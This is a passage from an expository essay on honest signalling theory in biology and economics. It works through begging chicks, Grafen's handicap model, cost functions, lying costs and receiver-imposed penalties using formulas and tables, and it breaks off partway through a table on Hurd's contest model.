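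Godfray had assumed that a given signal costs every chick the same, which makes honest signalling costly. Each intensity of begging between the lowest and the highest is the honest signal of some chick, so the marginal cost has to be 0.04 per unit at every intensity, and a hungry chick's cost builds up at that rate from the lowest intensity to its own. If the best-fed chick incurs no cost, the others incur a cost of 0.04 for each unit of food they get beyond what the best-fed chick gets. The table compares these costs with those that Lachmann and colleagues achieved.

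| Chick's condition, q | Food the parent wants to give | Food the chick would choose | Cost of honest begging if it is the same for all chicks | Cost in the 2001 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hungriest) | 3.67 | 5.05 | 0.092 | at most 0.0001 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 3.22 | 0.046 | at most 0.0001 |
| 2.5 (best fed) | 1.38 | 1.65 | 0 | at most 0.0001 |

The hungriest chick's own gain from its food is 0.84, so under Godfray's assumption begging uses up about a ninth of that gain. In the 2001 version, begging uses up almost none of it, although the parent feeds every chick exactly as before.

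To get there, Lachmann and colleagues let the marginal cost depend on the chick's condition. They measured each signal by the amount of food it elicits and set the marginal cost to

0.04 + (0.08/π) · arctan[b(r − r*(q))]

The arctangent is an S-shaped function that rises from −π/2 to π/2 and passes through zero in the middle. The marginal cost is therefore close to zero for a chick that asks for much less than its honest share, exactly 0.04 at the honest request, and approaches 0.08 for requests well above it. The number b controls how abruptly the marginal cost changes. Lachmann and colleagues numerically found values of b for which the cost of honest begging never exceeded 0.0001.

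For example, the hungriest chick can request 3 units at almost no cost, because its honest share is 3.67 units. A chick with q = 1 has an honest share of only 2.53 units. If it requested 3, its signalling cost would be about 0.038 higher than for an honest request, and it would gain only 0.011 from the extra food.

The costs also have to track the truth very precisely. To bring the hungriest chick's cost down to 0.0001, b has to be roughly 2,500. The chick's marginal cost then climbs from 0.02 to 0.06 within less than a thousandth of a unit of food. It's hard to think of anything in a nest that would set the cost of begging so precisely. But the theorists chose the 0.0001 target, and a much cruder cost function would still spare the chick most of the 0.092 cost.

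### Grafen's courting males

Grafen's model needed one more step, because its costs and benefits multiply. A male of quality q, between 0.2 and 0.8, sends a signal of strength s, and a female responds with an inclination to mate, r. Her best response is to set r equal to his quality. His payoff is r^0.3 · q^s, where q^s is his chance of survival. A male who doesn't signal is certain to survive. With a signal of strength 1, a male of quality 0.8 has an 80% chance of surviving, and a male of quality 0.2 has a 20% chance.

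The display that maximises the payoff also maximises its logarithm, which is 0.3 log r + s log q. Benefit and cost are now separate terms in a sum, so the method used for the chicks applies. The logarithm of a quality below 1 is negative, so the second term is a cost of −log q for each unit of display.

That rate stays the same however large the display is. For a male of quality 0.8, the first unit of display costs as much as any later one, so his cost can't stay near zero up to the honest level of display and then rise steeply. Grafen's choice of q^s therefore ruled out almost free honest signals from the start. If the worst male does not display, the best male loses about 12% of his chance of survival by signalling honestly, and a male of quality 0.5 loses about 16%.

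Lachmann and colleagues replaced the exponent s with a general function F(q, s), which lets the cost of further display depend on the display's size and the male's quality. When a male signals honestly, the marginal benefit of seeming slightly better is 0.3/q. An arctangent function centred on that value kept the cost of honesty below 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, which reduces survival by at most 1%.

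Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom called Grafen's formula a "strong and arbitrary constraint". "Arbitrary" seems a little harsh, because a modeller who knows nothing more about a display would naturally first guess that it lowers survival at a constant proportional rate. The problem was that Grafen generalised from this one formula to all signals of quality.

By then, Grafen had described the purpose of a companion model more modestly. In a letter, *A Note on Errors in Grafen's Strategic Handicap Models* (1998), Steven Siller reported mistakes in the proofs of both 1990 papers. Sign errors had invalidated the proof that the companion model, of sexual selection, has only one signalling equilibrium. Siller could neither prove nor disprove that it does, but he had constructed similar models with infinitely many. Grafen accepted the corrections in a published reply and wrote that the idea had been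 "to produce a specific example" of how the handicap principle could work. Such an example can show that costly signals may be honest, but not that honest signals must be costly.

### From possible cost functions to real ones

The 2001 proof takes the payoffs of signaller and receiver as given and constructs a cost function to suit them. It shows that for smooth payoffs of this kind, there is a smooth cost function under which honest signals have as low a cost as one likes. Honest signals may still be costly under the cost function a species actually has.

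Animals do not choose their cost functions. If begging is dangerous because it attracts hawks, a loud call puts a hungry chick and a well-fed one at much the same risk. Godfray's assumption then holds, and the cost is again 0.092. Lachmann and colleagues call the assumption quite reasonable for that situation and accept that the models then predict costly signals. How low the cost of honesty falls in nature depends, in their words, on the ability of signalling systems to "find" cost functions that change abruptly around the truth, but the proof includes no mechanism by which they would do so.

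Researchers who agree on the mathematics still disagree about what it means for the handicap principle. Chisausky and colleagues separate the principle from what they call the handicap *hypothesis*, which is that some honest signals are costly because they cost worse signallers more. They consider the principle false and the hypothesis sound. In their view, low-cost and high-cost honest signals lie on one scale and are stable for the same reason. Számadó and colleagues want biologists to abandon the handicap paradigm, because the cost to honest signallers never explains their honesty. They are right about that, but biologists still have to study a bird to learn whether its display costs little.

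### Vector fields and traits that others judge

A year later, Bergstrom, Számadó and Lachmann (2002) published a simpler way to solve such games, which they called a vector-field method, in *Separating equilibria in continuous signalling games*. The method assigns an arrow to every point of a plane whose horizontal axis is the signaller's quality and whose vertical axis is the strength of the signal. The slope of each arrow shows how fast the signal must rise with quality for marginal cost to equal marginal benefit at that point. A separating strategy is a curve that follows the arrows from the lowest quality to the highest.

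In Grafen's game, for instance, the arrow at quality q has a slope of 0.3/(−q log q). The slope is about 0.93 at a quality of 0.2, dips slightly, then rises to 1.68 at a quality of 0.8. A curve that starts with no display at 0.2 and follows the arrows reaches a display of 0.59 at 0.8. Curves that start higher also follow the arrows, but they are not stable if females assume that a male without a display is of the lowest quality. The worst male would then stop displaying, because he would avoid the cost and females would rate him no lower.

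Changing the cost function changes the arrows. Bergstrom and colleagues used the method to confirm that continuous games can have low-cost separating equilibria even when signaller and receiver have conflicting interests.

They also applied it to a kind of game that the 2001 proof didn't cover. That proof assumes that giving no signal has the lowest cost for everybody. This isn't true of many traits, because they have uses besides communication. A swallow needs a tail to fly, and the best tail length for a strong bird may differ from the best length for a weak one. Siller gave the example of a coloured patch under the wing, made from pigments in the bird's food. If parasites leave a sick male with less pigment to spare, healthy males will have brighter patches even if no other bird looks at them.

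Bergstrom and colleagues justified mathematically the claim that a trait will grow beyond its natural optimum when other individuals use it to judge quality. This happens for the same reason that the honest dealer's cost stayed above zero. At the best tail length for flight, the cost curve is flat, so a slightly longer tail does almost no harm. If females prefer long tails, the extra millimetre brings a real benefit, so males grow it. Females can still work out each male's quality from his tail, so they are not deceived. But a male who kept to the best length for flight would now look worse than he is.

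Barn swallows fit this prediction. Chisausky and colleagues report that the birds' tail streamers are longer than the aerodynamic optimum, which increases with male quality. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, cite a study suggesting that the optimal length alone would convey almost all the information a female needs, so the extra length may add little information.

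Biernaskie and colleagues also calculated how large the exaggeration should be. In their model, the best trait size for purposes other than signalling rises by β for each unit of quality. A male's fitness falls along a bell-shaped curve as his trait departs from that size, and rises with the quality females attribute to him. The lowest-quality male does not exaggerate. In the units Biernaskie and colleagues use for comparison, exaggeration increases with quality and levels off at 1/β, where the marginal cost of a larger trait equals its marginal benefit.

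The bell-shaped curve then gives the cost of the exaggeration as a share of the fitness the same male would have if females rated him just as highly but his trait were at its natural optimum.

| β: how steeply the natural optimum rises with quality | Exaggeration of the best males' trait | Fitness lost to the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

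Males approach these limits as quality increases, and the percentages depend on the bell-shaped curve, but the pattern is more general. When β is large, a weak male who copied a strong male's trait would be far from his own optimum and would suffer heavily for it, so strong males need little exaggeration to stand apart. When β is small, copying does a weak male little harm, and strong males must exaggerate much more.

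This is one way nature could supply the kind of cost function the 2001 proof requires, without punishment. It requires only a trait whose most useful size already depends strongly on quality. On this account, extravagant ornaments such as the peacock's train began as traits only weakly related to quality, while traits that were already good guides to quality could become signals with hardly any change. The work also led Grafen, one of its three authors, to accept in print that honest signals need not be costly.

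## Which assumptions make honest signals costly again

The almost cost-free honest signals described in 2001 depend on a cost function that rises abruptly at the truthful signal, so honest signals become costly again if something rules out such functions. We can look for what might do so by separating what honesty requires of a cost function from what modellers have added to it.

### What honesty fixes and what it leaves free

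Számadó and colleagues derived a formula in 2023 for every smooth cost function under which signalling can be honest. As in the 2001 proof, H is what a signaller gains from the receiver's response, and r* is the response the receiver wants to give a signaller of quality q. Label each signal by the response r that it asks for. If the signaller's payoff is its gain minus its cost, the cost of asking for r must have the form

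C(q, r) = E(q) + H′·(r − r*) + (½H″ + ε)·(r − r*)² + …

H′ and H″ are the slope and curvature of the gain at r*, and ε is any positive number. (Számadó and colleagues add the function to fitness instead of subtracting it, so their signs are the opposite of these.) The terms do different jobs:

- The *level*, E(q), is the equilibrium cost, which an honest signaller pays.
- The *slope*, H′, sets the marginal cost equal to the marginal benefit at the honest signal, so a tiny exaggeration gains nothing.
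- The *curvature*, ½H″ + ε, ensures that the honest signal is the best one nearby and not the worst. A signaller that departs from it by a small distance x ends up worse off by εx².

Honesty restricts the slope and the curvature but not the level. A signaller cannot change its own quality, and E(q) adds the same amount to the cost of every signal it might send, so the level does not affect which signal is best. Similarly, a licence fee or subsidy that stays the same whatever a dealer claims gives him no reason to claim more or less.

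Suppose again that buyers pay $150 for each mile per gallon they believe a car gets, and let ε be 75. The table shows four cost functions that differ only in level.

| Cost of the honest claim | Cost of claiming 1 mile per gallon less | Cost of claiming 1 more | Net loss from claiming 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $425 | $725 | $75 |
| $75 | $0 | $300 | $75 |
| $0 | −$75 | $225 | $75 |
| −$500 | −$575 | −$275 | $75 |

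Dealers have the same reason to be honest in every row. In the last row, a false claim is worth $275 to the dealer before he sells the car and a true claim is worth $500, so the extra $150 from a deceived buyer doesn't make up the difference. Számadó and colleagues made the same point with Godfray's begging chicks. They chose four different levels of equilibrium cost and constructed an honest equilibrium for each. One of the four, which they admit is unrealistic, rose and fell in a wave as the chick's condition improved.

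The honest claim in the third row costs nothing only because a weaker claim would earn the dealer $75. A smooth cost function is still rising at the honest signal, so if that signal costs nothing, a slightly weaker one must be beneficial in itself. The 2001 games contained no signals that were beneficial in themselves.

The formula's conditions concern only signals close to the honest one. Számadó and colleagues write that the higher-order terms, which the dots stand for, can take any values, but some values would make a very large lie profitable even though small lies are not. Anyone who builds a cost function this way has to check large lies separately.

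The formula also does not ensure that signallers of different quality send different signals. In Godfray's model, a parent wants to give the most food to a chick whose condition is about 0.22. A chick at 0.1 benefits so little from each unit of food that it would ask for about 2.2 units, roughly as much as a far healthier chick at 1.2. The parent would feed both correctly but could not tell them apart. Számadó and colleagues point out that the model avoids this problem by excluding chicks below 0.5.

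The level and the slope are harder to separate when components of fitness multiply, as mating success and survival do in Grafen's model. If a slightly larger display raises a male's mating success by 1%, it must lower his chance of survival by 1%, or he will exaggerate. One per cent of a 90% chance is 0.9 percentage points, while 1% of a 50% chance is 0.5, so the required slope depends on the level. In one passage, Számadó and colleagues call the equilibrium cost and the conditions for honesty independent in both kinds of model, but in another they say the terms are not independent when fitness components multiply. Both statements can be right, because the dependence disappears on a logarithmic scale, where products become sums.

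Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, reports that a prediction about what would undermine honesty depends crucially on multiplying mating success and viability instead of adding them.

### Two assumptions that rule out free signals

Grafen and Godfray obtained costly signals because of two restrictions on the level of the cost. They assumed that a stronger signal always costs more than a weaker one, and that signallers of the lowest quality send no signal and incur no cost. Every other honest signal must then be costly, because the cost is zero for silence and rises with signal strength. The argument also requires silence to cost nothing for every signaller, not only those of the lowest quality, but this was true in both models.

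How reasonable these assumptions are depends on the signal. A chick presumably uses more energy the harder it begs, and none on begging if it keeps quiet. A swallow's tail fits neither assumption, because the bird needs a tail to fly.

Even where both assumptions hold, they imply only that the cost is above zero, and the almost free signals of 2001 satisfied them too. Godfray's cost of 0.092 for the hungriest chick came from a much stronger assumption, that a given signal costs every chick the same. In *One problem, too many solutions*, Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) showed that the best-known prediction about begging comes from this same assumption. The prediction is that only one cost function makes begging honest, and that the cost is proportional to the fitness the parent loses by feeding the chick. It fails if the cost of a signal can depend on the chick's condition.

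Honest signals are expensive even if the cost depends partly on condition, as long as the cost cannot change abruptly.

### The least that an honest signal can cost

Let b be the marginal benefit of strengthening an honest signal. Suppose that no signal has a negative cost, and that the slope of the cost function changes by at most k per unit of signal. Together, these assumptions set a minimum cost for honest signals.

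At the honest signal, the slope of the cost function is b. One step of length x below it, the slope is at least b − kx, because it cannot have changed faster than k allows. It therefore stays positive for a distance of at least b/k below the truth. Over that distance the cost rises by at least the area of a triangle with base b/k and height b, which is

½ · (b/k) · b = b²/(2k)

The signal at the bottom of this stretch costs no less than zero, so the honest signal costs at least b²/(2k).

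The floor is lower for signallers whose signals are less than b/k above the weakest one, and it is zero for the lowest quality, which sends the weakest signal. For everyone else the floor can be reached, as in the car market, where the triangles gave honest dealers costs of $75, $7.50 and $0.75, the lowest possible for their values of k.

In Godfray's model b is 0.04, so honest begging costs at least 0.0008/k. The table applies this to the hungriest chick, which asks for 3.67 units of food.

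| Fastest change in marginal cost, k | Distance below the truth over which marginal cost rises from 0 to 0.04 | Least possible cost of honest begging | Share of Godfray's 0.092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 units of food | 0.04 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

k has to exceed 8 to get the cost below 0.0001, the target of the 2001 paper. Nearly all of the rise in marginal cost then happens within the last 0.005 units of a request for 3.67, or about one part in 700. The arctangent function in that paper was even steeper, with a k of about 64, because its marginal cost falls slowly as requests drop below the truthful one, and the small amounts that remain add up.

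The first rows give more support to the idea that honesty can have a low cost. Even a fairly crude cost function, one that starts to rise 0.4 units below the truth, could remove nine tenths of the cost that Godfray's assumption implies. The same calculation works for Grafen's males on a logarithmic scale. For a male of quality 0.5, b is 0.6, and k must be at least 18 to keep the loss of survival under 1%.

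Measurement errors can keep k low. Suppose a court fines a dealer $300 for every mile per gallon by which his claim exceeds the mileage it measures, and its measurements are off by up to 1 mile per gallon in either direction, with all errors equally likely. An honest dealer then escapes the fine half the time but pays $75 on average, exactly the floor for a k of 150. If the errors are at most 0.1 miles per gallon, he pays $7.50 on average.

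A harsher fine would save honest dealers money in this example. At $600 per mile per gallon, almost all of them would do best to understate their mileage by half a mile per gallon. Buyers would learn to add the half mile back, and the average fine would fall to $37.50.

Even if some signals have a negative cost, the derivation still shows that the honest signal costs at least b²/(2k) more than the least costly signal available to the same signaller. For a swallow, the least costly signal is a tail of the best length for flight.

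### When small lies cost almost nothing

Economists reached similar results by starting instead from cheap talk and adding a cost of lying, which could come from audits, the effort of falsifying figures or a dislike of lying. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses a sender who knows some quality x and makes a claim m about it, at a cost that rises with the distance between m and x. In one of its examples, the cost grows with the square of that distance.

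In a slightly simplified version, each unit of believed quality is worth b = 1 to the sender, and an exaggeration of m − x costs (k/2)(m − x)², with k = 5. If receivers took claims literally, an exaggeration of 0.01 would gain the sender 0.01 and cost only 0.00025, so nobody would stick to the truth. Receivers know this and discount what they hear. Senders then exaggerate up to the point where a further increase would cost as much as it gains, which is b/k, or 0.2.

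| True quality | Claim | Exaggeration | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each claim still corresponds to exactly one quality, so receivers can infer the sender's true quality. Signalling theory therefore counts these signals as honest, although nearly all of them are literally false. Senders gain nothing from exaggerating, but each would do worse by stopping alone. A sender of quality 1 that claimed 1 would save 0.10, but receivers would take its quality to be 0.8. All senders would be better off if they told the truth and receivers believed them, but that arrangement would collapse as soon as one sender exaggerated slightly.

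The cost of 0.10 is again b²/(2k), the least that the curvature allows. Honesty is costly here because the squared cost penalises small lies too little. Large lies are already deterred, since a lie of a full unit, told by someone who would otherwise tell the truth, costs 2.5 and gains only 1. With a flat cost of 1.2 per unit of exaggeration instead, that lie would cost less than half as much, but even the smallest lie would cost more than it gains, so everyone would tell the literal truth and incur no cost.

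Gullible receivers can take the place of a lying cost. Kartik and colleagues consider a financial analyst who wants the market to value a stock at b more than it is worth. A share α of investors believes whatever the analyst writes, and the rest infer the true value from the report. The analyst exaggerates by b/α, which is 2b if half of investors are gullible and 10b if a tenth are. Gullible investors overvalue the stock by that amount, so the average valuation is exactly b too high, as the analyst wanted. The analyst faces no penalty for exaggerating more, but doing so would push the average higher than the analyst wants.

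The analyst fares worse with a single investor who may or may not be gullible. The analyst exaggerates by the same amount but can't aim for an average response, and the investor's response misses the analyst's target whether or not the investor is gullible. If gullibility is rare, the analyst has to exaggerate enormously for the signal to stay informative, and the expected loss grows without limit as the chance of a gullible investor approaches zero.

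All of these senders need room to exaggerate. Kartik and colleagues assumed that quality has no upper limit, so a sender can always make a higher claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) examines what happens when there is a limit. With k = 5 and a scale that ends at 1, a sender of quality 0.8 already has to claim about 1, and better senders can't go any higher. Low-quality senders still reveal their quality, but the best ones bunch together at or near the top of the scale, where receivers can no longer tell them apart, as with glowing recommendation letters.

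Kartik found some bunching at the top however costly lying is. When the cost of lying, k, is very large, claims are close to the truth and the bunch is small; the limiting case is evidence that nobody can falsify. When k is close to zero, exaggeration is extreme and much of the information disappears; the limiting case is cheap talk. A weak cost of lying can therefore be bad for both sides, because senders bear the cost of exaggerating and receivers still cannot identify the best of them.

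### Costly signalling or trade-offs?

The model of Biernaskie and colleagues, in which signals evolve from traits that already varied with quality, has nearly the same mathematics as the lying model. The trait size that would be best for a male if nobody judged him corresponds to the truth, and the logarithm of his fitness falls with the square of his trait's distance from that size. The fitness that the best males lose by exaggerating, for example 39% when β is 1, is the floor b²/(2k) converted from a drop in log fitness to a percentage.

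Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that low-cost and extravagant signals belong to one general theory of costly signalling. The cost to honest males differs between signals, but all the signals are honest because it is "too costly to fake a dishonest signal". They keep the older theory's name, but the cost that matters is the cost of cheating, which no male incurs at equilibrium.

Számadó and colleagues want to drop the name too. In *A general signalling theory* (online December 2025, in print 2026), they propose a *signalling trade-off theory*. They define a trade-off as a relation between two quantities in which one cannot increase without the other decreasing. They argue that trade-offs, rather than costs, explain honesty, because a cost can't be interpreted without knowing what the signaller gets in return. A trade-off can even hold between two benefits, as in the last row of the dealers'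 table, where both the true and the false claim were profitable. They hold that signals are honest when signallers of different quality face different trade-offs.

Számadó and colleagues also criticise followers of costly signalling theory for repeatedly confusing it with the handicap principle, treating energy spent on a signal as if it were lost fitness, borrowing models from economics in which costs and benefits add up when in biology they usually multiply, and saying little about deception. They still want to keep the models but reinterpret them, a change they insist is "not merely a semantic quibble".

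Much of the new theory, though, overlaps with costly signalling theory. Biernaskie and colleagues also compare the cost of a false signal with its benefit, and their model includes a trade-off between attractiveness and everything else the trait is good for. When Számadó and colleagues compare the theories, they say costly signalling explains honesty by differences in marginal costs or benefits. That is hard to distinguish from their description of the new theory, "differential trade-offs in costs or benefits". In *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, a notice about the theory from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, István Zachar says that the real question is what it would cost someone to fake a signal, "in terms of what else they could have done", which also fits Biernaskie and colleagues' model.

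The word "handicap" is also ambiguous. Penn and Számadó found it used for ornaments that reduce survival, for signals that cost more than they need to, and for signals that evolve because they are costly. Biernaskie and colleagues call the peacock's train a handicap because it is extravagant. This need not contradict Számadó and colleagues, who deny that anything is a handicap in the third sense.

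Whether honest signals can have a negative cost also depends partly on the baseline. Biernaskie and colleagues measure cost from the trait size that would be best for purposes other than signalling, so no signal can have a negative cost. Take a male in their model whose best tail length would be 3 and who grows a tail of 4 to impress females. Setting aside the benefit of being chosen, he loses 39% of his fitness compared with a tail of 3. With no tail, he would lose 99%. His signal is therefore costly compared with a tail of 3 but beneficial compared with no tail, and his reason to be honest is the same either way.

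Számadó and colleagues state that differential trade-offs are necessary and sufficient for honesty when interests conflict. They are sufficient only if the difference is large enough to satisfy Hurd's inequality. In the two-type game, both types sent a signal even though it cost low types four times as much as high types.

They also predict that dishonest signals in nature cost as much as honest ones. This makes sense for mimicry. If an edible and a toxic butterfly face the same trade-off in producing a wing pattern, both can bear its cost. The prediction does not hold in a hybrid equilibrium, where a false signal may cost a low type 4 while a true one costs a high type 2, and some low types still cheat. Biologists could test the prediction by measuring the costs that persistent cheats incur.

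Számadó and colleagues also predict that animals close to death will exaggerate, because they have little future left to lose. This prediction is less useful for choosing between the theories, because it follows just as easily from the view that the cost of faking keeps signals honest. For a dying animal, that cost has disappeared. The laboratory experiment they cite, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, is also less useful here, because it tested trade-offs against the handicap principle and not against the potential cost of faking.

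Their objection to adding costs and benefits is a serious point about modelling, but they take it too far when they write that equilibrium cost makes no sense in models where fitness multiplies. The best male in Grafen's model loses about 12% of his chance of survival compared with a male who does not display, and their own 2023 formula includes a term for the equilibrium cost in such models.

The most important difference between the approaches is how much they predict. Számadó and colleagues showed in 2023 that honesty alone does not determine the equilibrium cost, and they accept that predicting it takes further assumptions. Their own prediction, that every honest signal under conflicting interests involves a trade-off, is very hard to refute, because a smooth model cannot have an honest equilibrium without a trade-off. Biernaskie and colleagues added assumptions that a biologist can check,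 such as how steeply the best tail length for flight rises with a bird's quality. They predicted that, all else equal, species in which it rises steeply should have less exaggerated tails, which could turn out to be false. They add that extravagant signals may be less likely to evolve, since females who judge males by a trait only loosely tied to quality would often choose badly.

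## What makes cheating expensive

The cost of cheating can come from the signal itself, as with a swallow's tail, or from the receivers. When a false signal is as easy to produce as a true one, as in speech, the cost has to come from the receivers.

### The peacock and the sparrow

Lachmann and colleagues illustrated the difference with a peacock and a sparrow. Growing and carrying his train would cost a peacock just as much if no peahen ever looked at it. An exaggerated throat patch costs a sparrow something only when rivals attack it. The peacock's cost depends on the signal and the male carrying it, while the sparrow's depends on its own strength and how its rivals respond. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, used this difference to separate handicaps from conventional signals and placed risky signals between the two. For example, a threat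 that brings an animal within reach of its rival costs little if the rival retreats and a great deal if the rival strikes.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that only the peacock's signal is costly because it is harder to check than the sparrow's. A sparrow that doubts another's patch can move closer or start a fight. A peahen learns whether a male had good genes only from the fate of her offspring, which also depends on luck. Conflict of interest cannot explain the difference, since both birds signal to receivers whose interests differ from their own.

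They therefore predicted that signallers will use cheap conventional signals when interests coincide or when receivers can check the claim, and costly signals otherwise. They expected people to use costly signals in one-off encounters, for qualities that nobody can verify, and whenever a liar would gain more from the lie than they could expect to lose through punishment. This might explain conspicuous consumption, the showy spending that the economist Thorstein Veblen described in 1899. The prediction is slightly too simple, because signallers whose claims nobody can check may also stay silent, or be honest only part of the time, as in a hybrid equilibrium.

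People bear many costs that depend on an audience. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019), in *Content, Cost and Context*, distinguish resources that a signaller spends, risks or forgoes. The host of a feast spends money, while a reporter who publishes a story risks a job, losing it only if the story turns out to be unfounded. Barker and colleagues think anthropologists have probably overlooked many reliable signals by concentrating on obviously costly acts. They suggest asking people how they would respond to a hypothetical cheat, because penalties are rare when most people are honest.

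Lachmann and colleagues also argued that costs imposed by receivers may last longer than the costs of producing a signal. Natural selection favours peacocks that can grow the same train at lower cost, and enough such innovations could make the signal worthless. A sparrow cannot reduce the cost of being attacked by its rivals. Only the rivals, as receivers, could do that, and Lachmann and colleagues thought they would have little reason to. But if attacking a cheat is dangerous, receivers do have a reason to stop.

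House sparrows illustrate how attacks could keep a signal honest, but they are weak evidence that this happens, because their patches may carry little information about dominance. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published and six unpublished studies of whether male house sparrows with larger patches are more dominant. The average association was small and may be zero, and in the unpublished studies it was essentially zero. A later analysis of 74 studies across many species linked coloration to aggression, but *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* (Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio, 2026) rechecked 11 of those studies, found problems with the data from eight, and concluded that it remains unclear how widely colour patches signal status.

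### Punishing the claim and not the words

A buyer who was promised 30 miles to the gallon and gets 20 may sue the dealer, start a fight or tell everyone in town. If the dealer had said 10, the buyer would probably not be angry, although the claim would have been just as false. Lachmann and colleagues used this example to show that people punish falsehoods that help the liar or harm the listener, but not others. The dealer's cost is therefore flat for claims up to the true mileage and rises steeply for claims above it, which is the shape needed for honesty to cost almost nothing.

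Which false signals benefit the signaller depends on the situation. A strong animal may gain by looking weak if this draws weaker rivals into fights they will lose. Some receivers punish understatement as well as exaggeration. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports that, in one cooperative fish, individuals with an artificially darkened facial stripe received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and those with a paled stripe received 1.5 times as much.

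When receivers impose the cost, a signal can mean anything they take it to mean. In Hurd's 1997 model of contests, rivals use two displays, A and B, and a population can be stable with either one meaning "strong". Barker and colleagues give religious head coverings as a human example. The cloth itself has no link to the wearer's character, but other people police who wears it. By contrast, a peacock could not advertise his quality with a small train, because any male can carry one.

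Sentences raise a further problem, which Lachmann and colleagues illustrate with a language of six words: goat, rabbit, apple, one, two and three. Someone who needs food makes one of nine possible requests to a fairly sympathetic kinsman by naming a number and an item. If honesty depended on a separate cost for each word, "two" would have to cost enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two. If a second goat is worth 20 to that person, "two" must cost at least 20 more than "one". But a second apple may be worth only 1 to someone who needs it, so nobody would ask for two apples.

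When a kinsman resents an unjustified request for two goats, his resentment is a cost of the whole request. The word "two" carries no cost of its own, so people can still use it to ask for apples. Lachmann and colleagues concluded that signallers with conflicting interests could not have started to combine words into sentences until receivers imposed the costs. People who want the same outcome do not need such costs.

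### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be the gain from a lie, d the chance that receivers detect it, and P the penalty if they do. The lie costs the liar d × P on average, so it does not pay if

d × P > G

If a lie gains the signaller 100 and receivers detect it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter it. This is the two-type condition with d × P, the probability of detection times the penalty, as the cost of cheating. If receivers never punish by mistake, honest signallers lose nothing, however large the penalty is.

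The formula assumes that the liar keeps the gain even after detection. Often the liar loses it, for example when a buyer returns the car and gets the money back. Only undetected lies then bring a gain, so the condition becomes d × P > (1 − d) × G.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the liar keeps the 100 | Penalty needed if a detected liar forfeits the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 10,000 | above 9,900 |
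| 10% | above 1,000 | above 900 |
| 50% | above 200 | above 100 |
| 100% | above 100 | above 0 |

Cheating needs hardly any penalty when receivers can always check a claim before acting on it, but the penalty has to be severe when they can seldom check. Barker and colleagues mention religious practices such as private prayer, where the main penalty for neglecting them is the stigma of failing on the rare occasion when someone has to perform them in public.

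False accusations make deterrence more expensive. If receivers punish an honest signaller with probability f, honesty costs f × P on average, and lying is deterred only by the additional risk it brings:

(d − f) × P > G

If receivers detect 10% of lies but also punish 2% of honest signallers, deterring a lie worth 100 takes a penalty above 1,250. Honest signallers then lose at least 25 on average. If honest and dishonest signallers ran the same risk of punishment, no penalty would deter lying.

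### When receivers misread signals

A peacock's burden comes from the train he actually has, while the harm a sparrow suffers for its patch depends on how rivals perceive it. If rivals misread the patch, honest sparrows suffer too, just as honest dealers paid fines when a court measured mileage imprecisely.

Suppose that being rated one unit higher is worth 1 to a signaller. Receivers read the signal with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2, so about two thirds of readings are within 0.2 of the signal. Receivers eventually learn the signaller's true quality and fine the signaller p for each unit by which their reading exceeded that quality.

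Without reading errors, any p above 1 would make everyone tell the truth, and nobody would pay a fine. With errors, a slightly stronger signal always raises the signaller's average rating, but it raises the fine only in cases where the signal reads as an overstatement. The signaller therefore does best at the point where

p × (chance of a fine) = 1

| Fine per unit, p | Best signal compared with the truth | How often the signaller pays a fine | Average loss |
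|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.17 above | 80% | 0.24 |
| 2 | equal | 50% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.13 below | 25% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.26 below | 10% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.47 below | 1% | 0.07 |

Signallers tell the literal truth only when p is 2, and even then they pay a fine half the time. Harsher fines make them leave a safety margin. Receivers can add this margin back, as the car buyers did, so signallers lose nothing beyond the fines.

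A harsher fine lowers the average loss, but with diminishing returns. Raising p from 2 to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half. Halving the reading errors cuts it by exactly half at any level of p, because the safety margin and the loss are both proportional to the size of the errors. So once fines are moderately high, clearer signals help honest signallers more than higher fines do. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expected natural selection to favour precise signals where receivers impose the costs. They suggested that language is well suited to precise signalling because speakers can be careful and repeat themselves.

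### Why receivers would check and punish

All of this assumes that receivers will check claims and punish false ones. Lachmann and colleagues admitted that they had only sketched this part of the argument, and that a full account would have to explain why enforcement is stable. A sparrow that attacks a cheat risks injury, and a buyer who sues a dealer spends time and money, while other sparrows and buyers share the benefit. Barker and colleagues call this a second-order free-rider problem. Each receiver would rather leave the punishing to others, but if they all do, lying no longer carries a penalty.

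Hurd's 1997 model avoids the problem because no bird attacks to punish another. Two birds compete for something minor, such as a few seeds. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong bird always beats a weak one. They display at the same moment, giving signal A if strong and signal B if weak. A bird then flees from a rival that signals greater strength than its own and attacks one that signals equal strength. If the rival signals less strength, the bird pauses before attacking, which gives the rival time to escape.

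Suppose the seeds are worth 10, a fight between equals costs each bird 3, and an attack by a strong bird costs a weak one 12. The table shows how a weak bird fares.

| Weak bird's display | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | Flees: 0 | Fights, with an even chance of winning: 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
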